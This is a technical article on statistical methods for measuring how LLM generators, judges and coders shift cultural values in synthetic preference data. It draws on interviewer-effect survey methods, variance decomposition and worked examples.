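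However, most of the prompts, including coding, translation and reasoning tasks, have little to do with cultural values. To find relevant items in existing datasets, Bhatia and colleagues converted their value questions and the data into numerical representations of meaning and kept the items that were similar enough to the questions. To compare generators, the analyst should match on the prompt alone, since a search that also uses the responses could select different kinds of prompts for different generators.

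Suppose this search finds 640 prompts about work and family, or 1 per cent of the total. Each generator would have answered about 150 of them, and any two would have only 28 in common. Indirect comparisons help, since generators A and C can be compared through B if A and B share some prompts and B and C share others. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of a difference would be about 4 points, so an analyst could detect a gap of 15 points but would probably miss one of 5.

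The generators are also less varied than one would expect from 17 models. Ten of them belong to what Cui and colleagues call the LLaMA series. They included several sizes of similar models on purpose, so that a style of writing would appear in both good and bad responses. This helps separate style from quality, but ten related models are a poor sample of the leanings that other developers' models might have.

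The judge is a harder problem. In the data of Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 rated responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Its own responses averaged 4.498, and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, averaged 4.483. The next model, WizardLM-70B, averaged 4.146. Without a second judge, we cannot tell from these ratings whether GPT-4 wrote the best responses or favoured text like its own. Similarly, if GPT-4 rated career-centred advice higher, we could not tell whether this was because of the advice's values or its clarity.

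Cui and colleagues did use other judges to evaluate a model trained on their data, but not to rate the dataset itself. On the same 266 pairs, the model's average win rate was 67.3 per cent with GPT-4 as judge, 76.1 per cent with Claude 3 Sonnet and 64.3 per cent with a majority of three people. Changing the AI judge moved the result by almost nine points. Since the dataset's responses are public, anyone can add the missing judges. To select better training data, Lee and colleagues rescored the stored responses with a separate reward model and by their similarity to answers from GPT-4o. A second and third judge could likewise rescore the existing responses to the 640 work and family prompts.

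### Crossing generators with judges

Even with several judges, a judge's bias is easy to miscalculate. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) used models from four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. One model from each family answered 194 general prompts. A different model from each family then compared every pair of responses to each prompt in both orders, making 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). Each judge therefore saw responses from another model in its own family, but never its own.

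The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families' responses. Counting a tie as half a win, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0 per cent of the wins available to them, and the Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7 per cent. The other three judges gave Qwen's responses 54.4 per cent and Yi's 42.1 per cent, so each of the two judges favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Comparing how each judge scored its own family and the other families suggests instead that the Qwen judge had a strong bias (62.0 per cent against an average of 46.0) and the Yi judge had none (49.7 per cent against 50.1). That comparison is misleading because the other three judges also scored Qwen's responses higher than Yi's.

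The algebra shows where the first calculation goes wrong. Write the share of wins that judge j gives generator g as

P(j, g) = ½ + q_g + γ_jg

where q_g is the support that generator g gets from the judges as a group, and γ_jg is the extra support it gets from judge j. Both average zero across the generators, and γ also averages zero across the judges. For a family f, comparing its responses with other responses before the same judge gives

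(4/3)(q_f + γ_ff)

while comparing its own judge with the other judges on the same responses gives

(4/3)γ_ff

Only the comparison between judges removes q_f, which mostly reflects quality here. Using it, the researchers estimated the bias towards a judge's own family at 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. The overall bias hardly changed when they controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. The comparison suits value data because nobody has to say which advice is correct. However, any leaning that all the judges share is part of q_f, so the comparison removes it too.

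The order of the responses had a much larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two responses, the judges named a different winner in 55.4 per cent of cases. Averaging the two orders turns these cases into ties, which removes the position bias but also hides any real preference on those pairs.

Other studies differ on how common such favouritism is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all the judges of medical answers favoured their own model's answers, even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three generators answered the same questions, and no model family showed a detectable preference for its own answers after the researchers subtracted human ratings and the view shared by unrelated judges. In a creative task in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most judges scored their own selections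 higher, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's harshness. The bias may depend on the models and the task, and none of these studies tested conflicts between values, so a developer has to measure it for its own judges and prompts.

A small design could use 200 prompts about value conflicts and three generators from different developers. Each generator writes two drafts per prompt, for 1,200 drafts in all. There are four judges: one related to each generator, and one from a developer with no generator in the test. Each judge picks the better of the two drafts each generator wrote for a prompt, which gives 600 pairs. It also compares the three generators' first drafts with each other, which adds three pairs per prompt, or another 600. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, for 9,600 judgements across the four judges. At half a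 cent per draft or judgement, the total would be $54.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Content scores of different generators on the same prompts | Generator effect on the drafts |
| Choice scores of different judges on the same mixed pairs | Differences between the judges' leanings |
| Wins for one generator's drafts from its related judge and from the others | Favouritism towards a related model |

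Reusing the drafts across judges lets the developer tell whether a judge chose the career draft more often because of its leaning or because of the drafts it received. If each judge received only its own generator's pairs, as in the opening example, the developer could compare only complete pipelines.

Extra money would probably be better spent on another judge than on another wording of the judge's instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes a multilingual experiment in which the judge's identity accounted for 8.7 per cent of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2 per cent. On summarisation, the judge's share was 43.8 per cent.

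### Changing the leaning within one generator

Random assignment can show that generator A writes more career-centred advice than generator B, but not that a difference in values is the reason. A may also write longer drafts or be better at finding practical solutions, such as a carer, and no assignment of prompts can separate these causes.

A stronger test changes only the generator's leaning. The developer gives one generator the same prompts twice, once with an instruction to put family duty first and once with an instruction to put personal ambition first. Anything the two versions share, such as vocabulary, knowledge and skill, cannot explain a difference between their responses. The comparison in Cairo worked in much the same way, because the same interviewers worked with and without a headscarf.

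Researchers already make data this way for other purposes. Bhatia and colleagues instructed a model to support or oppose a named value, which produced preference pairs with a known gap. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) used one small model to answer prompts under five conditions: with no added instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, with a focus on empathy, and with a focus on equality. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes 66 training sets that a single Qwen model generated, each under a specification for a different value.

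An instruction meant to change one value can also change other parts of a draft. "Answer as someone who votes for the Republican party" may alter tone and vocabulary as well as opinions, and a model told to defend a position it normally avoids may write a short or weakly argued draft. The two instructions should therefore have the same length and form and differ only in the value. The developer should also include a neutral instruction, and check that the drafts are similar in length and that judges rate them equally clear.

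The developer can instead fine-tune two copies of the generator on opposite answers to the same value questions, as Liu and colleagues did with their paired teachers. Neither copy then needs an instruction to lean one way, so the test is closer to the natural case, where the leaning comes from training. Fine-tuning costs more than using an instruction and requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. It can also harm the model's other abilities, so both copies need the same amount of training.

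Either version gives the developer a scale for judging the ordinary comparison between generators. Suppose the family instruction produces career-centred advice in 30 per cent of cases and the ambition instruction in 70 per cent. A 10-point gap between two generators without these instructions is then a quarter of the gap the instructions produce. If the instructions barely change the content scores, either the specification leaves little room for a leaning or the coder is missing it, and finding no difference between generators would be less reassuring. The test shows how a leaning can affect the data, but a similar gap between generators without the instructions could still come from style or skill.

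### The nearest published studies

Some published studies of synthetic value data use parts of this design, but none appears to use all of it. The full design would either assign prompts to generators at random or give every generator the same prompts, and it would also include several judges and a measure of the values in the drafts.

| Study | Comparison of generators | Several judges | Values measured |
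|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Random four of 17 per prompt | No | No |
| Awuni and colleagues | All four on every prompt | Yes | No |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Three, with the same template | No | In the students only |
| *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* | Survey answers, not preference data | No | Yes |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study is the closest in subject because its generators wrote documents intended to teach concern for animals. But they presented the comparison as a test of data quality and did not code the documents for values. Methods exist for each part of the design, but nobody has yet shown how large generator effects on cultural values are in a preference dataset.

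### Refusals and filters

Random assignment ensures that the generators receive comparable prompts, but not that the responses that end up in the dataset can be compared fairly. Surveys have the same weakness. West and Elliott (2014) attribute the total variance between interviewers to differences in who agrees to take part and differences in how people answer. An interviewer who persuades more busy people to take part will collect different answers without influencing what anyone says.

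*The Perils of Straying from Protocol* (Ngongo, Frick and colleagues, 2015) describes how a small rule change affected the samples drawn by three interviewers in an informal settlement in Nairobi. The change let them interview the closest neighbour when nobody was home at a selected household, and their samples then differed significantly in six demographic characteristics. For example, the two women on the team were less likely to interview poorer residents, by factors of 2.8 and 7.7.

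A pipeline makes the same mistake if it replaces a refused prompt with a similar one, or if it repeats the prompt until the generator complies, because the response it finally gets may be unusual for that model. The developer can safely retry a request that failed for technical reasons, but should record a refusal as the result. Partial refusals also matter. When one prompt in ULTRAFEEDBACK asked for a description of being on stage, one model wrote as if it had been there, while another began by explaining that an AI assistant has no such experience. Some generators may similarly answer a question about a difficult father by recommending a counsellor.

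Refusals alone can create a gap between generators. Suppose two generators would give identical advice on 1,000 prompts, favouring the family in 500 and the career in 500. Generator A answers them all, but generator B refuses 150 of the prompts on which it would have favoured the family, because they mention a parent's medical details. Of B's 850 responses, 59 per cent favour the career, against 50 per cent of A's. The gap disappears when the comparison is limited to the 850 prompts that both answered, where the figure is 59 per cent for each.

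Both comparisons are correct, and the developer should report both. Training a student on B's data would make it favour the career more often, and the comparison on shared prompts shows that refusals are the reason. This is easy to see with full crossing, because the log also contains A's answers to the prompts that B refused. With one generator per prompt, the developer can only compare refusal rates within each stratum.

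Quality filters can do similar damage after generation. A filter, often itself a model, usually checks responses for quality and for adherence to the specification, as the one applied to the 66 single-value datasets did. If a generator's drafts are evenly divided but the filter removes 10 per cent of the career-centred ones and 30 per cent of the family-centred ones, 56 per cent of the remaining drafts will favour the career. The developer should keep the rejected drafts and compare each generator's content scores before and after filtering. A gap that appears only after filtering comes from the filter, or from a difference in quality that coincides with the values.

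Some exclusions are unavoidable, and the fairest approach is to set the criteria before looking at the results. Awuni and colleagues dropped six of their 200 prompts for all four families because at least one response to each prompt failed a check of length and quality. They also excluded a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge returned a tie in 88.5 per cent of cases. They set these criteria before calculating any favouritism. Dropping a prompt for every generator keeps the comparison fair, but the results then apply only to prompts that all the generators can handle.

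### Data without random assignment

In many existing datasets, the generators worked on different prompts. Most surveys have the same problem, and in *The anchoring method*, Michael Elliott, Brady West and colleagues propose a partial remedy. In their example, one telephone interviewer works shifts that reach 50 people aged 65 or over, and another reaches 150 younger people. Age then appears to depend entirely on the interviewer, although the difference comes from the shifts. A standard analysis would treat the 200 interviews as two independent observations of whether people are 65 or over.

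The method begins with an *anchor*, a variable that interviewers are unlikely to affect but that is correlated with the answer of interest. Age could be the anchor for self-rated health. The analyst then fits both variables together:

anchor: xᵢⱼ = μₓ + uᵢⱼ

answer: yᵢⱼ = μ_y + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μₓ and μ_y are the averages, bⱼ is interviewer j's shift, and uᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ are the remaining differences between respondents. The terms u and e can be correlated, and the interviewer's shift applies only to the answer. If one interviewer's respondents are unusually old, the model predicts that they will report worse health and attributes that part of the difference to the respondents. Only the part that age does not explain counts towards the variance of bⱼ. With several anchors, the analyst can first use them to predict the answer, then use the prediction as a single anchor.

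To test the method, the researchers simulated 30 interviewers with 30 respondents each. They sorted the respondents by a hidden variable, such as time spent at home, and then divided them up so that each interviewer's respondents were similar to one another. The table shows how much each analysis overestimated the interviewer variance on average when the true variance was 0.1 and the true mean was zero. Standard adjustment means adding the anchors to the model as ordinary explanatory variables.

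| Correlation among the variables | No adjustment | Standard adjustment | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| 0.75 | 0.568 | 0.074 | 0.078 |

Anchoring removed most of the false variance when the problem was severe, but the estimate was still nearly twice the true value. Standard adjustment did about as well on this measure, but it was less likely than anchoring to detect when the true average answer differed from zero.

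The researchers also applied the method to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, using age, sex, education and race as anchors for self-rated health. The factor by which interviewers appeared to multiply the variance fell from 2.06 to 1.51 on average across the states, and its highest value fell from 8.45 to 3.72. This drop is consistent with the method working but cannot confirm it, because the true values are unknown.

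For synthetic data, the anchor has to be something the generator could not influence. The prompt's topic or language would qualify, as would a coder's rating of how strongly the prompt leans towards family or career, if the generator did not write the prompt. A better anchor might be the content score of an unrelated model's answers to all the same prompts, since it should correlate closely with the generators' own scores. The method still works only if the anchor captures how the prompts differed between generators. If one generator received the more desperate letters and neither the topic nor the outside model's answers reflect this, the resulting difference in answers will look like a generator effect. *The anchoring method* acknowledges that only real random assignment also removes unobserved differences.

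The variance between generators is also hard to estimate when there are only two or three of them. A survey agency has to accept such limits because it cannot repeat last year's interviews under the same conditions. A developer usually has the prompts on file and can send a few hundred of them to every generator for a few dollars, so anchoring is needed only for datasets whose generators are no longer available.

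## Splitting the variance, with a worked example

After coding the responses, a developer can split the variation in them into a part that comes from the generators and a part from everything else. The arithmetic is the same as for interviewers and can be done by hand on a small invented example.

Eight generators follow the same specification. Each receives a different random set of 500 prompts from a pool of 4,000 and writes one response per prompt. In every prompt, individual freedom conflicts with family duty. A coder scores each response 1 if it favours freedom and 0 if it favours duty.

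| Generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share favouring freedom | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.61. Generators 1 and 8 are 20 points apart, but even identical generators would have differed a little, because each answered different prompts.

### From eight averages to ρ

The developer compares two estimates of variance, called mean squares. The mean square between generators depends on how far the eight averages lie from 0.61:

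MS_between = 500 × [(−0.09)² + (−0.06)² + … + 0.11²] / (8 − 1) = 500 × 0.0288 / 7 = 2.057

The mean square within generators depends on how much responses by the same generator vary. Scores of 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of p(1 − p), so

MS_within = 500 × [0.52 × 0.48 + 0.55 × 0.45 + … + 0.72 × 0.28] / (4,000 − 8) = 500 × 1.8744 / 3,992 = 0.235

If the generators had no effect, both figures would estimate the same variance, and their ratio F would be close to 1. Here F is 8.76. A generator effect inflates only the first figure, which estimates σ_w² + mσ_b², while the second estimates σ_w² alone. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the workload leaves the generators' own variance:

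σ_b² = (2.057 − 0.235) / 500 = 0.00364

ρ = 0.00364 / (0.00364 + 0.235) = 0.0153

The square root of σ_b² is 0.06, so generators typically differ from their average by about six points. A ρ of 0.015 would be ordinary for interviewers. With 500 responses per generator, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.0153 = 8.6, so the 4,000 responses carry about as much information as 464 independent ones.

If the developer treated the responses as independent, the margin of error around 61 per cent would be 1.5 points. The design effect raises it to 4.4 points, which is still too narrow because the developer has only eight averages from which to estimate how much generators vary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated yes-or-no labels for several texts by the same person. Accurate intervals needed corrections for both the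 effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. Here, eight generators give seven degrees of freedom, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.36 and the margin becomes 5.4 points.

The estimate of ρ needs an interval too. If the true ρ were 0, F would fall between 0.24 and 2.29 in 95 per cent of tests. Dividing the observed F by each of these limits gives

lower limit = (8.76/2.29 − 1) / (8.76/2.29 + 499) = 0.006

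upper limit = (8.76/0.24 − 1) / (8.76/0.24 + 499) = 0.066

The effective sample size could therefore be anywhere from about 120 to about 1,050. The generators almost certainly differ, but the data give only a rough estimate of how much generators vary in general. The interval also assumes that the generators' shifts are roughly normally distributed, and eight generators are too few to check this.

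### Why more responses barely help

With G generators, the effective sample size is

Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As the workload m grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving the same ceiling as for interviewers, G/ρ. Here it is 8/0.0153, or about 523.

| Design | Responses | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 generators, 50 responses each | 400 | 1.7 | 229 |
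| 8 generators, 500 each | 4,000 | 8.6 | 464 |
| 8 generators, 5,000 each | 40,000 | 77.4 | 517 |
| 40 generators, 100 each | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1,592 |
| 1 generator, 4,000 | 4,000 | 62.1 | 64 |

Collecting ten times as many responses from the same eight generators increases the effective size by only 53. The last row is a common case, since many synthetic datasets come from a single generator. Such a dataset, however large, provides at most as much evidence as 65 independent responses about what generators in general would write under this specification.

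A small ρ can also mislead because it describes single responses, not the overall average. The generators account for 1.5 per cent of the variance of single responses, so knowing the generator hardly helps to predict a particular response. But they account for 89 per cent of the variance of the overall average, because the differences between responses average out over 4,000 responses, while the differences between generators average out over only eight generators. Published decompositions use both kinds of percentage, which are easy to confuse.

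### A model with every source

The hand calculation puts prompts, judges and coders together in the within part. If several judges and coders handled the same material, the developer can separate them with a *mixed model*. Let y be the score that coder c gives to the draft that judge j preferred, from those that generator g wrote for prompt p when the specification named target population t. Then

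y = μ + τ_t + π_p + φ_f + b_g + λ_j + κ_c + δ_gt + e

| Term | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall average | The score averaged over everything |
| τ_t | Target population | How far the data for one population lie from the average, which is desirable if the populations really differ |
| π_p | Prompt | How strongly a situation pulls any response one way, as a dying father would |
| φ_f | Model family | A shift shared by related generators, such as several sizes of Llama |
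| b_g | Generator | The further shift peculiar to one generator |
| λ_j | Judge | A judge's tendency to prefer drafts that favour freedom |
| κ_c | Coder | A coder's tendency to record drafts as favouring freedom |
| δ_gt | Generator by target | A generator's extra shift for one population |
| e | Remainder | Chance, and any combination of sources that the model omits |

The model is "mixed" because it estimates specific numbers for some terms, such as the average for each target population, and only a variance for others, such as how much prompts differ. Standard software such as R's lme4 package can fit it, where including (1|prompt) in the model formula adds a variance for prompts.

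Leaving out the prompt term can make a test look much more precise than it is. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) gave four chatbots 120 prompts asking them to recommend professionals such as estate agents, and ran each one five times per chatbot. Whether a response named a person depended partly on the prompt, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

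Repeating prompts also lets the developer separate chance from the effect of the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the variation between a model's answers to the same question and "data noise" for the variation due to which questions the researcher sampled.

Each term can be estimated only if the study design separates it from the others. If every family has one generator, φ_f and b_g always occur together, and no software can separate them. If the only coder misreads one generator's style, the error becomes part of b_g. Modelling a judge's favouritism towards a related generator, which Awuni and colleagues measured, requires a further term for each pairing of generator and judge.

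### When a generator distorts one culture more than another

The generator-by-target term matters most for data that simulate several populations. Suppose two generators write responses for South Korean and Swedish personas, with these shares favouring freedom:

| | South Korea | Sweden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 45% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Generator 2 | 60% | 71% | 65.5% |

The generators differ by 8 points on average, but the gap is 15 points for South Korea and 1 point for Sweden. A model without δ_gt would estimate the same 8-point gap for both populations. A developer who tested only the Swedish data would conclude that the two generators are interchangeable.

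Interviewers can also differ in one setting but not in another. Hox (1992), in *Modeling Interviewer Effects with Multilevel Models*, analysed the pace of 515 interviews by 20 interviewers, some face to face and some by telephone. Socially confident interviewers took longer than others face to face, but confidence made no difference by telephone. Hox suggests that confident interviewers behaved more sociably in person, while all interviewers kept to the task on the telephone.

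### Adding the generator's own stance

If the developer gave the generators a value questionnaire beforehand, the model can include the result. Write s_g for generator g's measured stance, and replace its shift with

b_g = βs_g + u_g

Here β is the change in the data for each unit of stance, and u_g is the part of the shift that stance does not explain. If the variance of u_g is much smaller than that of b_g, stance accounts for most of the differences between generators.

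Hox did this with interviewers, who accounted for 14 per cent of the variance in pace (ρ = 0.14). After Hox allowed for differences between respondents, three interviewer characteristics (previous training, extroversion and a preference for the telephone) explained a further 43 per cent of the original variance between interviewers. But Hox tested nine characteristics on 20 interviewers. Even if none of the nine mattered, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5 per cent level would be over a third, assuming independent tests.

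Eight generators provide even weaker evidence, because the developer has only eight pairs of a stance and a shift, despite the 4,000 responses. The correlation between stance and shift has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and for an observed correlation of 0.7 the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.94. Other differences between the generators, such as size or training data, could also produce the same ranking.

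Measurement error in the questionnaire makes a real link harder to detect. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* compares two sources of noise, repeated sampling and rewording, with the spread between 12 models on ten survey questions. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question. If noise makes up half the variance of the measured stances, the estimated β will on average be half its true size, and a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.5. Averaging over many wordings reduces the noise, but the number of pairs can be increased only by adding generators.

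### A random sample or a fixed list

The calculation of ρ treated the eight generators as a random sample. According to Hox, that choice makes sense if one can imagine a large population of possible cases from which the study drew some. Hox's interviewers fit this description, but the three interview methods did not, so the analysis treated the methods as a fixed list.

Language models are a borderline case between random and fixed effects. There is no register of models to sample at random, and developers choose them for price, quality or terms of use. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) treat seven models as a sample of those that researchers use to label text, but they acknowledge that they did not draw the models at random and had none from the Claude or Gemini families. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and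 Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing instead treats models as fixed, and only prompts and test items as random, because researchers usually pick models on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of them.

The margin of error depends on this choice. If the eight generators are a fixed list and each will write an eighth of the final dataset, their differences add no uncertainty to the dataset's average, and the margin is 1.5 points. If they stand for generators in general, the margin is 5.4 points. Both margins are correct, but the narrower one applies only to these eight generators.

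Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula for the cases in between, which they use for judges. If someone picks K at random from a fixed list of K_tot, the choice adds this amount to the variance of the average:

(σ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the shifts on the list. For the eight generators, σ² is about 0.0032. Picking one of them at random to write the whole dataset adds a standard deviation of 5.6 points, picking four adds 2.1 points, and using all eight adds nothing.

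Treating the models as a fixed list is right for a developer who has to choose among the eight available. Only the analysis that treats them as a random sample can estimate how different the data would have been with another model, or with next year's versions of these, and that estimate is only as good as the sample. Eight models from three companies that trained on one another's outputs would probably understate the variance.

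A random-sample analysis can also improve the estimates for individual generators, because an extreme average is usually partly due to chance. The analysis multiplies each generator's distance from the overall average by σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/m), which is 0.89 in the example. The estimate for generator 8 falls from 72 to 70.7 per cent. With only 50 responses per generator and the same variances, the factor would be 0.44 and the estimate 65.8 per cent.

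### Working with few generators

An estimate of σ_b² from only two or three generators is too imprecise to be of much use. Suppose three generators score 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 on 500 prompts each. The mean square between generators is 0.05, smaller than the 0.238 within generators, so the formula gives a negative variance and most software reports zero. But the 95 per cent interval for ρ reaches 0.014, almost the value found for the eight generators.

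Comparing the generators directly avoids the problem, because it requires no inference about other models. In the main example, generators 1 and 8 differ by 20 points, with a standard error of 3. But eight generators form 28 pairs, and testing them all at the usual 5 per cent level would probably produce a false difference. Dividing that level by 28 raises the smallest significant gap from about 6 points to about 9.6, which eight of the pairs exceed. No correction is necessary if the developer chose a single comparison beforehand, such as the current generator against its proposed replacement.

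A permutation test checks whether the generators differ at all, without assuming a normal distribution. The developer shuffles the generator labels among the responses, recalculates F and repeats this several thousand times. If the real F exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling has to follow the original assignment, so labels may move only within a stratum or, with full crossing, among the responses to one prompt.

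Permutation also shows how little a comparison between groups of generators can prove. Suppose four of the eight come from Chinese developers and four from American ones. There are only 70 ways to divide eight generators into two labelled groups of four, so even if all four Chinese models scored below all four American ones, the two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. With two models on each side, it could never fall below 0.33, whatever the number of responses.

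A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible different values of σ_b are before seeing the data. A prior that favours small values but allows large ones prevents an estimate of exactly zero. Decades of interviewer studies suggest a ρ below 0.02 in most cases. There is no such record for generators, so with three of them the prior would largely determine the result. The developer should report the result under at least two priors so readers can see how much it depends on the prior.

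### Yes-or-no outcomes

The formulas above treat scores of 0 and 1 like any other numbers. Messing considers this adequate when the underlying rate is between about 0.3 and 0.7, and recommends checking the results with a logistic model when the rate is more extreme. A logistic model sets log[p/(1 − p)], instead of p, equal to the same sum of terms, which keeps every predicted share between 0 and 1.

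The same leaning changes the percentages less where nearly all responses already agree. A shift of 0.25 on the logistic scale raises a share of 50 per cent to 56, but a share of 95 per cent only to 96. A generator could therefore seem to distort one culture more than another merely because its responses for the second culture were already close to unanimous. This does not explain the difference between South Korea and Sweden in the example, since the gap between the generators on the logistic scale is 0.61 for South Korea and 0.05 for Sweden.

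Logistic regression software usually reports a different version of ρ, which fixes the within-generator variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. For the eight generators, this version would be about 0.019 instead of the ordinary 0.015. The design effect for a percentage requires the ordinary version.

Ordinary confidence intervals also perform badly for high or low shares in small samples. Anglin describes a classifier that finds 88 per cent of 30 relevant texts. The ordinary interval runs from 76 to almost 100 per cent, whereas the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50 per cent, runs from 72 to 96. A developer who estimates a coder's error rates from a few dozen human-coded responses faces the same problem.

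### Shares measured in AI evaluation

The closest published evidence on these variances is about models that judge or label texts, so it can guide estimates of the judge and coder terms but not the generator term.

Messing calls the general approach *total evaluation error*, after total survey error. It treats the items, the prompt wording, the temperature, the choice of model and their combinations as separate sources of error in an evaluation. A small pilot estimates the size of each, and a formula then predicts the precision of other designs.

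One application used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts about hazards such as hate speech and violent crime. Three AI judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreements over particular responses added 16.7 per cent, and differences in how the judges responded to the wording of their instructions added 12.4 per cent. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent. With any one judge removed, the three judge-related parts still made up 68 to 83 per cent of the variance, so the result did not depend on a single judge.

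Like the 89 per cent in the example, these are shares of the variance of an average, and they would change with the number of items and judges. They also don't measure differences between the four models that wrote the responses. Messing counted each combination of prompt and response as one item, so any such differences are part of the variation between items.

When an evaluation ignores such sources of variance, more data can make its conclusions worse. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In simulations with one judge, one wording and 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 per cent of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

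Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, and ran every combination three times. The designs differed in ways most researchers would consider harmless, such as whether the model received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. The table shows how much each source of variation changed the estimated share of tweets in each category. The design effects are cumulative, so the last row includes everything above it.

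| Source added | Offensive language: standard deviation | Design effect so far | Hate speech: standard deviation | Design effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 points | 1.0 | 0.86 points | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

Repeating the same set-up gave almost the same percentages, but the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent across all combinations of model and task design. The effects of task design also varied between models. Batching raised the estimated share for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that improved one model's estimate could make another's worse.

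The design effects of 77 and 111 apply to a researcher who uses one model and one task design for all 3,000 tweets, so they are comparable to the 62 for the single generator that wrote 4,000 responses, not to the 8.6 in the worked example. Dividing the variance due to model choice by the variance of single labels gives a ρ of about 0.006 for offensive language and 0.02 for hate speech. The invented 0.015 lies between them, so it is a reasonable planning figure until someone measures ρ for generators.

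The share of variance due to the model also depends on what the model is scoring. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with investors on 13 measures. On average, a third of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, a third from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and a third from disagreements over particular transcripts and other residual variation. The agreed part was 74 per cent for sentiment but only 13 per cent for integrity, which is closer to a cultural value.

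One study does split the variance in generated responses, though it measures creativity. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. The choice of model explained 41 per cent of the variance in originality and 51 per cent in the number of ideas. These shares are much larger than 1.5 per cent partly because every prompt set the same task. Prompts about many different family conflicts would add variance and so reduce the generators' share, even if the generators differed just as much.

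The choice of model can account for a small share of the variance even when the models have a large error in common. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the teaching in primary-school maths lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error, and the models shared much of the rest.

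### Choosing between generators, prompts and judges

Messing's projection formula divides each variance by the number of cases over which the design averages it. For a test in which G generators answer the same P prompts and J judges assess all the drafts, it becomes

Var(average) = σ_G²/G + σ_P²/P + σ_J²/J + σ_GP²/(GP) + σ_GJ²/(GJ) + σ_PJ²/(PJ) + σ_e²/(GPJ)

The double subscripts mark combinations. For example, σ_GP² is large if generators react differently to particular prompts.

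Suppose a pilot estimates the variance as 0.0036 for generators, 0.143 for prompts, 0.0016 for judges, 0.04 for the interaction of generator and prompt, 0.0004 for generator and judge, 0.01 for prompt and judge, and 0.0398 for the remainder. These invented figures add up to the total variance, and prompts account for 60 per cent of it. The costs below assume two drafts per generator and prompt, judgements in both orders, and half a cent for each draft or judgement.

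| Design | Standard error of the average | Standard error of a difference between two generators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 generators, 200 prompts, 1 judge | 5.9 points | 4.0 points | $16 |
| 8 generators, 200 prompts, 1 judge | 5.4 | 4.0 | $32 |
| 4 generators, 400 prompts, 1 judge | 5.5 | 3.5 | $32 |
| 4 generators, 200 prompts, 2 judges | 5.1 | 3.2 | $24 |
| 4 generators, 2,000 prompts, 1 judge | 5.2 | 3.0 | $160 |
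| 4 generators, 200 prompts, 4 judges | 4.6 | 2.6 | $40 |
| 8 generators, 200 prompts, 4 judges | 4.0 | 2.6 | $80 |

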